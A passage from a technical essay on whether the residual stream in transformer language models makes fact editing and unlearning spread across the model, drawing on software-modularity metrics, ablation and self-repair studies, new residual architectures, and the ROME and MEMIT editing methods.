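| **D** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the two-step dependencies. The only one here runs from A to C through B. Multiplying by the matrix again gives only zeros, so no chain is longer than two steps. The program therefore has three direct dependencies and one indirect one. Counting each module as dependent on itself adds four more, which makes 8 of the 16 possible entries, a propagation cost of 50 percent. A change to a randomly chosen module can reach two of the four modules on average, including the module itself.

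If a programmer removes B's dependence on C, A's indirect dependence on C disappears too, and the propagation cost falls to 6/16, or 37.5 percent.

The same arithmetic shows how a shared global variable differs from a shared interface. If all four modules read and set one global variable, each depends on all the others and the propagation cost is 100 percent. If A, B and D instead communicate only through an interface defined in C, each depends on C and itself, while C depends only on itself, so the propagation cost is 7/16, or about 44 percent. A change to C can still affect everything, as can a change to the core of a bow-tie network, but changes to A, B or D affect nothing else as long as they respect the interface.

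MacCormack and colleagues found that Linux was more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Mozilla's developers then redesigned it to be more modular, and it ended up more modular than Linux. The researchers call their results exploratory, and this was only one redesign, but it shows that developers can substantially loosen a tightly coupled program. However, Stevens and colleagues warn that dividing an existing program tends to make it more complex, because its parts already share so much code.

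Even when software has a high propagation cost, most changes don't do widespread damage, because they preserve whatever the other files rely on. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (2013) estimates that a change to a random file could directly affect 10 files on average, and indirectly more than 2,300. Developers could hardly have kept releasing Firefox if each change had broken thousands of files.

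### Independent modules around a blackboard

In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program that interpreted spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and correctly interpreted 90 percent of test sentences. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that the program's modules, called knowledge sources, communicated through a shared database called the blackboard rather than calling each other.

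The blackboard held hypotheses about what the speaker had said, arranged in levels such as syllables, words and phrases. One knowledge source turned segments of sound into hypotheses about syllables. Each new syllable hypothesis triggered a second knowledge source, which looked up words containing that syllable. Others joined words into phrases, and one rated the credibility of every new or modified hypothesis.

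This arrangement made many changes local. Different people could write, test and modify knowledge sources independently, so a linguist could work on grammar without knowing how the acoustic modules worked. The team also tried out alternative versions of the system by adding or removing particular knowledge sources.

The modules could work together because the blackboard had a fixed format. *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* describes how each hypothesis had the same set of attributes at every level, including its position in time and its credibility rating. Its label came from a set suited to its level, such as words at the word level. A new module that followed this format could exchange results with existing modules.

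Ownership was much looser, since any knowledge source could modify any hypothesis. But a knowledge source could add a competing hypothesis instead of overwriting an existing one. If the system could not determine whether the speaker had said "till" or "tell", both could stay on the blackboard with their own ratings. Each knowledge source also had a narrow job, which limited what it was likely to modify. A shared medium therefore allows local changes if its format is fixed and there are limits, even informal ones, on which module changes what.

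In Hearsay-II, putting a knowledge source's internal calculations on the blackboard either failed or made the system intolerably slow, so most knowledge sources kept private data structures for their own work. HARPY, a rival system from the same university, compiled its knowledge of sounds, words and grammar into one large network. In the official comparison in 1976, Hearsay-II's lowest error rate was 9 percent, against 5 percent for HARPY, which was also faster. Erman and colleagues attribute HARPY's accuracy partly to its efficiency, which let it consider more possible interpretations, and partly to more extensive debugging. They expected more complex kinds of knowledge to be hard to fit into HARPY's network.

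This result fits the training claim. An integrated design can outperform a modular one if the only goal is accuracy on a fixed task, but modularity is useful when someone needs to change the system.

### What nobody specifies in the residual stream

The residual stream has something in common with each of these designs, but it combines their features differently.

| Shared medium | What the designers specify about each entry | Who can write | Effect of a new write |
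|---|---|---|---|
| Global data area | Its name and type | Any module that uses the area | Replaces the old value |
| Parnas's storage module | The functions for reading and changing it | Any module, but only through those functions | Replaces the old character |
| Hearsay-II's blackboard | Its level, attributes and possible labels | Any knowledge source | Adds a hypothesis or modifies one |
| Residual stream | Nothing beyond the fixed number of dimensions | Any component | Adds to the numbers already there |

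The stream's width is fixed, so no edit to a component's weights can cause the problem with variable X, where changing the length of one item disturbed every module. The terminal example is a closer match, because an edited component can write along a direction that other components already use for something else. Since the stream is a sum, the new write shifts the old value instead of replacing it. But the sum does not show which component contributed what, whereas "till" and "tell" remain separate on a blackboard.

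Nobody specifies a format for the stream, but training produces conventions: later components learn to read what earlier ones write. The subspaces described in *Talking Heads* work somewhat like the smaller data areas that Stevens and colleagues recommend. An edit that writes "Rome" in the form that later components already read could therefore be as local as a new hypothesis on Hearsay-II's blackboard. But the editor has to infer the conventions from the model's weights and behaviour, and nothing stops an edit from violating them.

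How serious this problem is depends on how strongly each later part of the model responds to the directions that an edit changes. Propagation cost does not measure this, because it only counts the pairs of parts in which an effect is possible. A model with 32 blocks has 64 attention and MLP parts in a fixed order, and each can affect itself and every later part, which gives 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 of 4,096 possible pairs, or about 51 percent. Every standard transformer with 32 blocks has this propagation cost, whether its facts are stored separately or mixed together.

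Some obstacles to local change have little to do with shared data. In another example from Stevens and colleagues, a programmer moves a few instructions that occur in several places into one module. Later, one of the callers needs to read from tape instead of punched cards. Changing the read instruction in the shared module would break the module for the other callers. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password-cracking program and the Gospel creates the same difficulty, and clean interfaces would not remove it.

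*modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders* (Jackson, 2026) distinguishes two ways a program's structure can fail to match its functions. Conflation puts several functions in one module, and fragmentation spreads one function over several modules. Conflation corresponds to the overlap claim, and fragmentation to the parallel paths in the persistence claim. Jackson's example of excessive dependencies is the bank Monzo, whose software has more than 1,500 services with 9,300 dependencies between them. That is only about six dependencies per service, so splitting a system into many parts with few direct links does not by itself make it easy to change.

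Language models also lack source code. Parnas points out that the two designs for the indexing program could produce identical machine instructions and differ only in the versions that people read and modify. A trained model is like the machine instructions alone. It may contain a useful division of labour, but no other version records where one function ends and the next begins.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google proposed a much more pessimistic rule for machine learning, "Changing Anything Changes Everything" (CACE). Their main example is a model that combines many input signals. If one signal changes and developers retrain the model, the weights on all the others may change. Suppose two signals are always identical and the model gives each a weight of 0.5. If developers remove one and retrain, the other's weight rises to 1.

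Sculley and colleagues argued for the rule from their experience of running such systems and did not measure how far changes spread. Taken literally, the rule is too strong, because in ordinary linear regression, removing a signal that is uncorrelated with the others leaves their weights unchanged. The rule also concerns retraining, in which every weight can adjust. Editing one matrix while freezing the rest can change the inputs to other components but not their weights. The rule is more relevant to unlearning by fine-tuning, which can change weights throughout the model.

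## Removing layers from networks with residual connections

Propagation cost counts the parts of a network that a change could reach but doesn't measure how much the network depends on each part. Researchers measure that dependence by ablation, in which they delete a part or replace its output and then test what the network can still do. The most direct comparison of networks with and without an additive path comes from image recognition.

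### Deleting a layer with and without a skip connection

In a plain network, each layer's output replaces its input. A residual network has skip connections, which add each block's input to its output, so a block that computes f(y) from an input y passes on y + f(y). Transformers update their residual stream in the same way.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a plain network with 15 layers and a residual network with 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then deleted one layer or block at a time and tested the network without retraining it. Deleting any layer from the plain network reduced it to guessing, with an error rate of about 90 percent. Deleting a block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the blocks that reduce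 the image's resolution, where the damage was modest.

The intact residual network misclassified 6.10 percent of test images. Removing ten random blocks raised the error rate to about 20 percent, and removing 20 severely reduced performance.

Veit and colleagues explain this resilience by counting paths. Two residual blocks turn an image y into

y + f1(y) + f2(y + f1(y))

so the image can reach the output through neither block, through either one, or through both. Each further block doubles the number of paths. Deleting a layer from a plain network breaks its only path, whereas deleting a block from a residual network leaves half the paths intact. Deleting ten blocks leaves one path in 1,024.

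That still sounds like a heavy loss, but deletions mostly break long paths. If d of n blocks are missing, the share of paths through x blocks that survive is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With ten of 54 blocks missing, about 34 percent of the paths through five blocks survive, but only 1.5 percent of those through 17 blocks and 0.04 percent of those through 27, the average length. The short paths seem to do most of the work. Almost all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45 percent of the total. When the researchers trained a network with a random 23 blocks at each step, so that it learned only from short paths, its error rate was 5.96 percent, about the same as the full network's.

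The paths are not really independent. In the formula above, f2 receives y + f1(y) as a single input, and a nonlinear function of a sum doesn't generally split into one term for each path. Counting paths therefore helps explain why the network survives a deletion, but we can't use it to predict how much damage the deletion will do.

The two networks also differed in depth, so one layer was a larger share of the plain network. But depth is unlikely to explain the difference in performance, because the residual network did far better with ten of its 54 blocks missing than the plain network did with one of its 15 layers missing. The residual network also didn't need special training to tolerate missing blocks. Randomly leaving out blocks during training made it only slightly more resilient.

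This is strong evidence against the idea that a shared additive path makes every change global, because deleting a whole block is a far larger change than editing a fact. However, the experiment measured overall accuracy, not whether any block held particular knowledge. If deleting a block barely lowers accuracy, the deletion can't have removed much that the network needed.

### The Hydra effect in language models

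Language models also withstand many deletions, partly because later layers compensate for them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this compensation after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

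Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's answer (the score that the model converts into a probability). Its total effect is how much that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer, replacing its output with what it produced for other prompts. The total effect should usually be larger, since later layers also lose an input they may need. But for most prompts and layers, it was smaller than the direct effect. In one case, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

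Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, causes such backup behaviour. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because they found the behaviour in a model trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the amount that logit falls when the head is ablated. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late layers, but it varied greatly between heads and even between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and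 Nanda therefore reject any single figure for how much of a loss models repair.

### How much normalization restores

Part of the repair comes from the final normalization and requires no response from later components. The output of a head that supports the answer often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the final vector, and normalization then magnifies everything that remains. For example, if the answer's logit is 15 and removing a head subtracts 0.5, a magnification of 2 percent restores about 0.3.

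Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization contributes around 30 percent, but they describe this once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of the repair, and they warn against treating it as precise. Two later works found smaller shares. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and found 0.97 logits of repair, about 0.14 of it from normalization. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute to normalization at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked. However, they changed the signal from only one or two neurons, and reversing a signal does not necessarily shorten the stream the way removing a head's whole output does.

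Most of the compensation must therefore come from later components. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) gives similar evidence from a vision model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not only on the size of the disturbance.

### Backups and counterweights

A later component can restore an answer in two ways. A backup supplies the answer when the usual component fails to. A counterweight opposes the answer in the intact model and opposes it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda describe an example where one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Deleting the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though no other component has replaced its contribution.

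The distinction matters for unlearning because a backup, unlike a counterweight, gives the model another way to produce the knowledge, which a developer would also have to find and remove.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like self-repair is mostly counterweights. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to its value for the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on only when the main signal fails should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 later directions they tested changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small, the intervention could reach ten of the heads that researchers had linked to a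 name-recall task. Seven of the ten also changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and all seven were counterweights.

The experiment is good evidence that much of the apparent repair is already active before any ablation. It doesn't show that backups are rare in general, because it mainly covered one kind of question and the researchers chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity.

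Gupta and colleagues found evidence of both mechanisms. In one of their prompts, for example, Mary and John might go to a store, where John gives a drink to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". Some attention heads find the name in the prompt and raise its logit, while "copy-suppression" heads lower it. Of the 0.97 logits of repair in GPT-2 XL, 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from all other components. Some of that 0.51 may also come from counterweights outside the identified suppression heads.

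They also compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order. When they removed heads contributing 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 and ended up slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. The suppression heads lower the right name's logit by about 1.1 in the smallest model but by only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has much less suppression to release.

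The largest model still had useful backups. When the researchers removed heads contributing about 0.85 logits, the answer's advantage fell by 0.58. It fell by 0.88 when they also kept selected backup heads from responding. These results concern names that a model copies from its prompt, so stored facts may behave differently.

### What addition makes possible

An additive network can lose a component without breaking down, and other components can then supply part of what is missing, as the persistence claim predicts. But the Pythia models all have an additive stream, and they recovered very different shares of what they lost, even when the losses were similar, so the stream doesn't by itself determine how much compensation a model develops.

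Training also affects how long content survives in the stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that successive layers add to the stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average similarity of about −0.2. Two random vectors in a 4,096-dimensional stream would almost never be this opposed. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B, an open model, and appeared about a fifth of the way through, so the additive design alone doesn't produce it.

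The next layer almost entirely cancelled some directions and strengthened others. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They suggest that a layer adds several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this explanation directly.

As Elhage and colleagues said, content remains in the stream until a component deletes it, but components routinely delete content. This weakens the part of the persistence claim that depends on old content remaining. It also creates a different problem for model editing, because the next layer may cancel part of what an edited layer writes.

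### Blocking some of the stream's content

Researchers can also leave every component in place and remove some of what the stream carries. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes an experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the stream that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the stream's content that a few of these directions can describe. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the stream.

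At each token position, the researchers found the ten most active directions and removed the stream's component along each one throughout a band of layers. They spared the tokens the model was most likely to produce next, so that the ablation would disrupt its reasoning more than its choice of words. The ten directions changed from one position to the next.

With the widest band of layers, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions, find an answer in a passage, classify sentiment and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Its accuracy on questions requiring two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. It also did much worse at completing analogies, translating, summarizing, decoding a simple cipher and answering trivia questions without a list of options, falling well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on mathematics problems declined much less when it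 wrote out its steps, perhaps because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

In another experiment, the researchers changed a single concept. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Information about the language was available for all three tasks, but only some of them relied on the direction the researchers had changed.

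These results suggest that the stream has internal divisions and that changing one part of its content can disrupt some abilities while sparing others. But the divisions separate different uses of information, not subjects such as virology and cooking. The ablation also left the weights unchanged, so it removed no stored knowledge. The researchers do not show that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules.

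Many later operations can share a direction in the J-space. For example, exchanging the direction for "France" with the one for "China" could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent at once. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such an exchange made the intended new answer the model's first choice 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Editing a shared direction is therefore convenient for changing all the answers that depend on it, but poorly suited to changing only one.

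### Designs that change the additive path

Developers have also begun to alter the path itself. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones. If the rows of a matrix X hold the streams, a layer F updates them by

X_new = BX + C F(AX)

A blends the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the existing streams. Training adjusts all three. With one stream and all three set to 1, this becomes the ordinary residual connection (*go-mHC*, 2026).

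According to *mHC* (2025), unrestricted mixing makes signals diverge and destabilizes training. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) prevent this by requiring the entries of B to be zero or positive and each row and column to sum to 1. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models use this design.

Having several streams does not automatically keep knowledge separate. Suppose that at every layer, each of two streams keeps 90 percent of its content and receives 10 percent of the other's. If a component writes a vector at strength 1 to only one stream, its strengths in the two streams are 0.9 and 0.1 after one layer, and about 0.55 and 0.45 after ten. The total is still 1, so mixing alone has deleted nothing, but the vector is now spread almost evenly across both streams. If B did not mix the streams, the vector would stay in the stream it was written to, although later layers could still read from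 and write to both.

Keeping the streams apart would therefore depend on training. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explores this by giving different streams different training objectives.

Attention residuals change how layers read, by replacing the plain sum of earlier outputs with a weighted average. In the formula that *Depth Memory* (2026) gives, layer l receives

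w(0)v(0) + w(1)v(1) + … + w(l − 1)v(l − 1)

Here v(0) is the embedding, v(i) is the output of layer i, and the weights are positive and sum to 1. Each layer compares its learned query vector with the earlier outputs to set the weights for each token. Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so a version that uses less memory sums the outputs within groups of layers and assigns weights to the groups. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model with 80 billion parameters, uses groups that each span four transformer blocks.

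This could make some changes more local, because a later layer can give an edited layer's output very little weight. But it could also make content harder to delete. If layer 5 writes a vector and layer 6 writes its negative, the two cancel for every later layer in an ordinary stream. With attention residuals, a later layer that gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.1 still receives the vector at a strength of 0.2. In the grouped version, this can happen only if the two layers are in different groups, or if they are in the current, incomplete group and its outputs are kept separate. The standard method rules out the second case because it adds those outputs into a running sum.

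A direct test would be to train models that differ only in their residual connections (an ordinary residual stream, hyper-connections or attention residuals), then apply the same edits and unlearning methods to each. If the additive path is the main obstacle, side effects and relearning should differ greatly between the models.

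## Rewriting one fact with ROME and MEMIT

Correcting a fact requires a much smaller change to a model than deleting a layer. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a single weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) can edit thousands of facts at once. The mathematics behind both methods is simple enough that we can calculate which other inputs an edit will affect, and by how much.

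### An MLP as a key-value memory

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME. The method is based on the idea that an MLP works as a key-value memory, which returns a particular value when it receives a particular key.

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first takes input from the residual stream and, after a nonlinear step, produces the list of neuron activations called the key, k. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to give the value, Wk, which the MLP adds to the stream. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key at the last token of the name should identify the tower, and the value should encode facts about it, such as its location in Seattle.

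Mor Geva and colleagues had earlier treated each neuron as a separate memory, with its input weights as the key and its output weights as the value. Meng and colleagues use the whole pattern of activations as the key, so two subjects can activate many of the same neurons and still have different keys.

One matrix can store many pairs. If v is a column of numbers and kᵀ is a row, their product vkᵀ is a matrix that turns any input x into v times the dot product of k and x. The matrix

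W = v1k1ᵀ + v2k2ᵀ

therefore stores two pairs. If both keys have length 1 and are at right angles, k1 retrieves exactly v1. If their dot product is 0.3, k1 retrieves v1 + 0.3v2, which is slightly contaminated. Training can find weights that remove the contamination, but this works for arbitrary values only if no key is a combination of the others. A space of 6,400 dimensions has room for at most 6,400 such keys, so a layer that stores more facts than that will usually have to tolerate some errors.

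### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to decide which layer to edit. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer.
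3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one recorded vector back in its place, then let the model continue. The more the right answer's probability recovers, the more that vector matters.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run. Restoring the residual stream to its clean value at layer 15, at the subject's last token, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

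Restoring the output of any single MLP made almost no difference, so the researchers restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, this raised the probability by up to 6.6 points for MLPs but only 1.6 for attention. Tracing identified a range of middle layers, and the MLPs within them, but not a single matrix that held the fact.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLPs add a subject's properties to the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies the requested property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an editor could write the new fact into any one of them.

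### ROME's update, symbol by symbol

Suppose we want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME first computes a key, k*, for the subject. It puts 50 short random texts in front of the name, records the MLP's activations at the name's last token each time, and averages them.

Next, ROME freezes the weights and uses gradient descent to find a value vector, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the chosen MLP outputs it at the subject's last token. ROME also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

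ROME then replaces the MLP's output matrix W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Wk* is the value that the old matrix returns for the Space Needle, so v* − Wk* is the correction that the edit has to add.
- C records how strongly, and in what combinations, ordinary text activates the neurons. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia.
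- C⁻¹k* is the subject's key, adjusted to rely less on patterns that are common in ordinary text.
- The denominator, k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, is a single number that scales the change so that the Space Needle receives exactly one full correction.

Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, as intended. Many other matrices also map k* to v*. ROME's formula gives the one with the smallest total squared error on the existing keys.

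The change is a column vector Λ times a row vector, so it has rank one and all its columns are multiples of Λ. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how such regularities can reveal which layer someone has edited.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they built for the purpose. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the true one in essentially all of 7,500 edits, and in 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. The edits work in only one direction. The key represents the Space Needle, so a prompt that asks for Seattle's famous tower doesn't retrieve the new value.

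### How much of the correction reaches another fact

The same formula shows what happens to a different key, k, such as the one for Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle. Multiplying W′ by k gives

W′k = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The market's new value is its old value plus a share, s, of the correction meant for the Space Needle. If neuron activations were uncorrelated and equally strong on average, C would be a multiple of the identity matrix and would cancel out of s. For keys of length 1, s would then be the cosine of the angle between the two keys. With a cosine of 0.3, 30 percent of the correction would be added to the market's value.

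A leak of this size may or may not change the answer. Suppose the edit adds 12 to the Space Needle's score for Paris relative to Seattle, and later layers respond in proportion. The market's score for Paris relative to Seattle then rises by 3.6. If Seattle was ahead by 5, the model still answers "Seattle", but if it was ahead by only 3, the answer changes. A test that checks only the answer would miss the leak in the first case.

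In practice activations are correlated, and C then reduces the leak onto some keys and increases it onto others. Suppose each key has two numbers, and the existing keys are four copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1). The edited key is (0.6, 0.8). Without C, the common key would receive 60 percent of the correction and the rare one 80 percent. With C, the shares are about 21 percent and 110 percent. The sum of squared leaks over the five keys falls from 2.08 to 1.37, but the leak onto the rare key grows. ROME protects ordinary text on average, but it may not protect an unusual subject whose key resembles the edited one.

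Meng and colleagues expected leaks of this kind. To make CounterFact a demanding test, they checked whether each edit also affected other subjects that shared the original answer, because such subjects tend to have similar internal representations.

The leak comes from overlapping keys. The additive stream plays no part in the calculation and only passes the leaked vector on. If k*ᵀC⁻¹k is zero, the edited MLP outputs exactly the same value for key k as before, however many components share the stream. If it isn't zero, the leak would occur even in a plain network where the MLP's output replaced its input.

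The stream may still contribute indirectly, because the MLP computes its keys from the stream's contents, and a crowded stream could make keys more alike. But some similarity is useful to the model, such as between the keys for two landmarks in the same city.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

ROME writes the whole correction into one matrix. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once by dividing each correction among several MLPs. This works because each MLP's output is added to the residual stream, so six MLPs can each supply about a sixth of the correction.

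In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It first searches for a vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the stream at layer 8, at the subject's last token. The gap between z and the current stream is the total correction. MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3. At layer l it asks the MLP to supply

(z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

where h is the current stream at layer 8. Layer 3 therefore aims for a sixth of the gap, layer 4 for a fifth of whatever remains, and layer 8 for all that is left.

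MEMIT measures the gap again after editing each layer, because a change in one affects the layers above it. For example, suppose the gap is 12 units and layer 3 supplies 2 of them, but layers 4 to 8 cancel 1. The remaining gap is 11 units, so layer 4's share is 2.2 instead of 2. Remeasuring helps with the cancellation between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues observed, at least within the edited range. The search for z accounts for the layers above 8, since it runs the rest of the model and checks the resulting answer.

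Within each layer, MEMIT inserts a whole batch of facts with

Δ = RK1ᵀ(C0 + K1K1ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the matrix, the columns of K1 are the new keys, and the columns of R are the corrections for them. C0 is the statistic C from ROME, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old memories get.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same two goals, preserving old associations and memorizing new ones. ROME requires an exact match to the new value, whereas MEMIT minimizes the combined squared error on old and new values. For a single edit with q = k*ᵀC0⁻¹k*, MEMIT delivers a fraction q/(1 + q) of the correction intended for a layer, or 90 percent if q is 9. Any other key still receives the same share s of what the edited key gets, so MEMIT's objective makes the whole change smaller without making it more selective.

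MEMIT performed much better than ROME on large numbers of edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT made the new answer more likely than the true one in 98.9 percent of cases, and in 88.6 percent of rephrased prompts. When the researchers applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, both figures were about 50 percent. ROME's performance had already begun to fall at 32 edits. Part of the difference comes from MEMIT handling the edits as a batch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of editing several layers.

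### Why tracing doesn't show where to edit

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this fact by fact, instead of comparing averages, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they traced how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP outputs. Separately, they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers between the first and the last. In one example, the false answer placed the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises it from 2 to 99 percent scores 97/98, or about 0.99.

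At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

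One reason for the weak correlation is that ROME nearly always succeeded. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little where success varied more. Hase and colleagues tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning as well, and added other tasks, such as erasing the right answer without supplying a new one. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 percent of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was almost no use even for erasure, where knowing a fact's location ought to help most.

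Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so, and that an edit at one layer can therefore override what five or ten others contribute. This fits the earlier conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. It also fits how the residual stream sums the layers' outputs, since later attention layers receive the total and not each layer's share. They admit the explanation is puzzling in one respect, because shuffling a transformer's layers can badly damage the model.

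The finding undermines the common inference that a fact is stored wherever an edit can change it. A successful edit at layer 6 shows that layer 6 can control the answer, but the old fact may be stored elsewhere and may remain after the edit.

### One mask that reverses most edits

ROME's success is also puzzling. Models can recall a fact in several ways, and later layers often compensate for a disabled component, so changing one matrix should not be enough. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) proposed that edits hide the old fact behind a stronger signal, and they looked for a way to remove that signal.

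They made 3,000 ROME edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, and then trained a single mask for all of them. A mask is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained the mask to make the old answer more likely than the new one, to remove no more than about a tenth of the weights, and to keep the model's behaviour close to the original's. If every edit depended on different weights, a mask trained on some edits should fail on others.

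The researchers tested the mask on 1,700 new edits involving the same ten kinds of relation. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on another 1,000. An edit counted as reversed if the old answer again became more likely than the new one.

| Method and model | Weights set to zero in the masked layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed |
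|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

Without the mask, the old answer was ahead in at most 7.2 percent of cases, and usually in almost none. Under a stricter test, the masked model's top prediction had to match the original model's, and it did for 60 to 78 percent of unseen edits. On ten kinds of relation absent from their training, the ROME masks reversed 77 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama-3.2.

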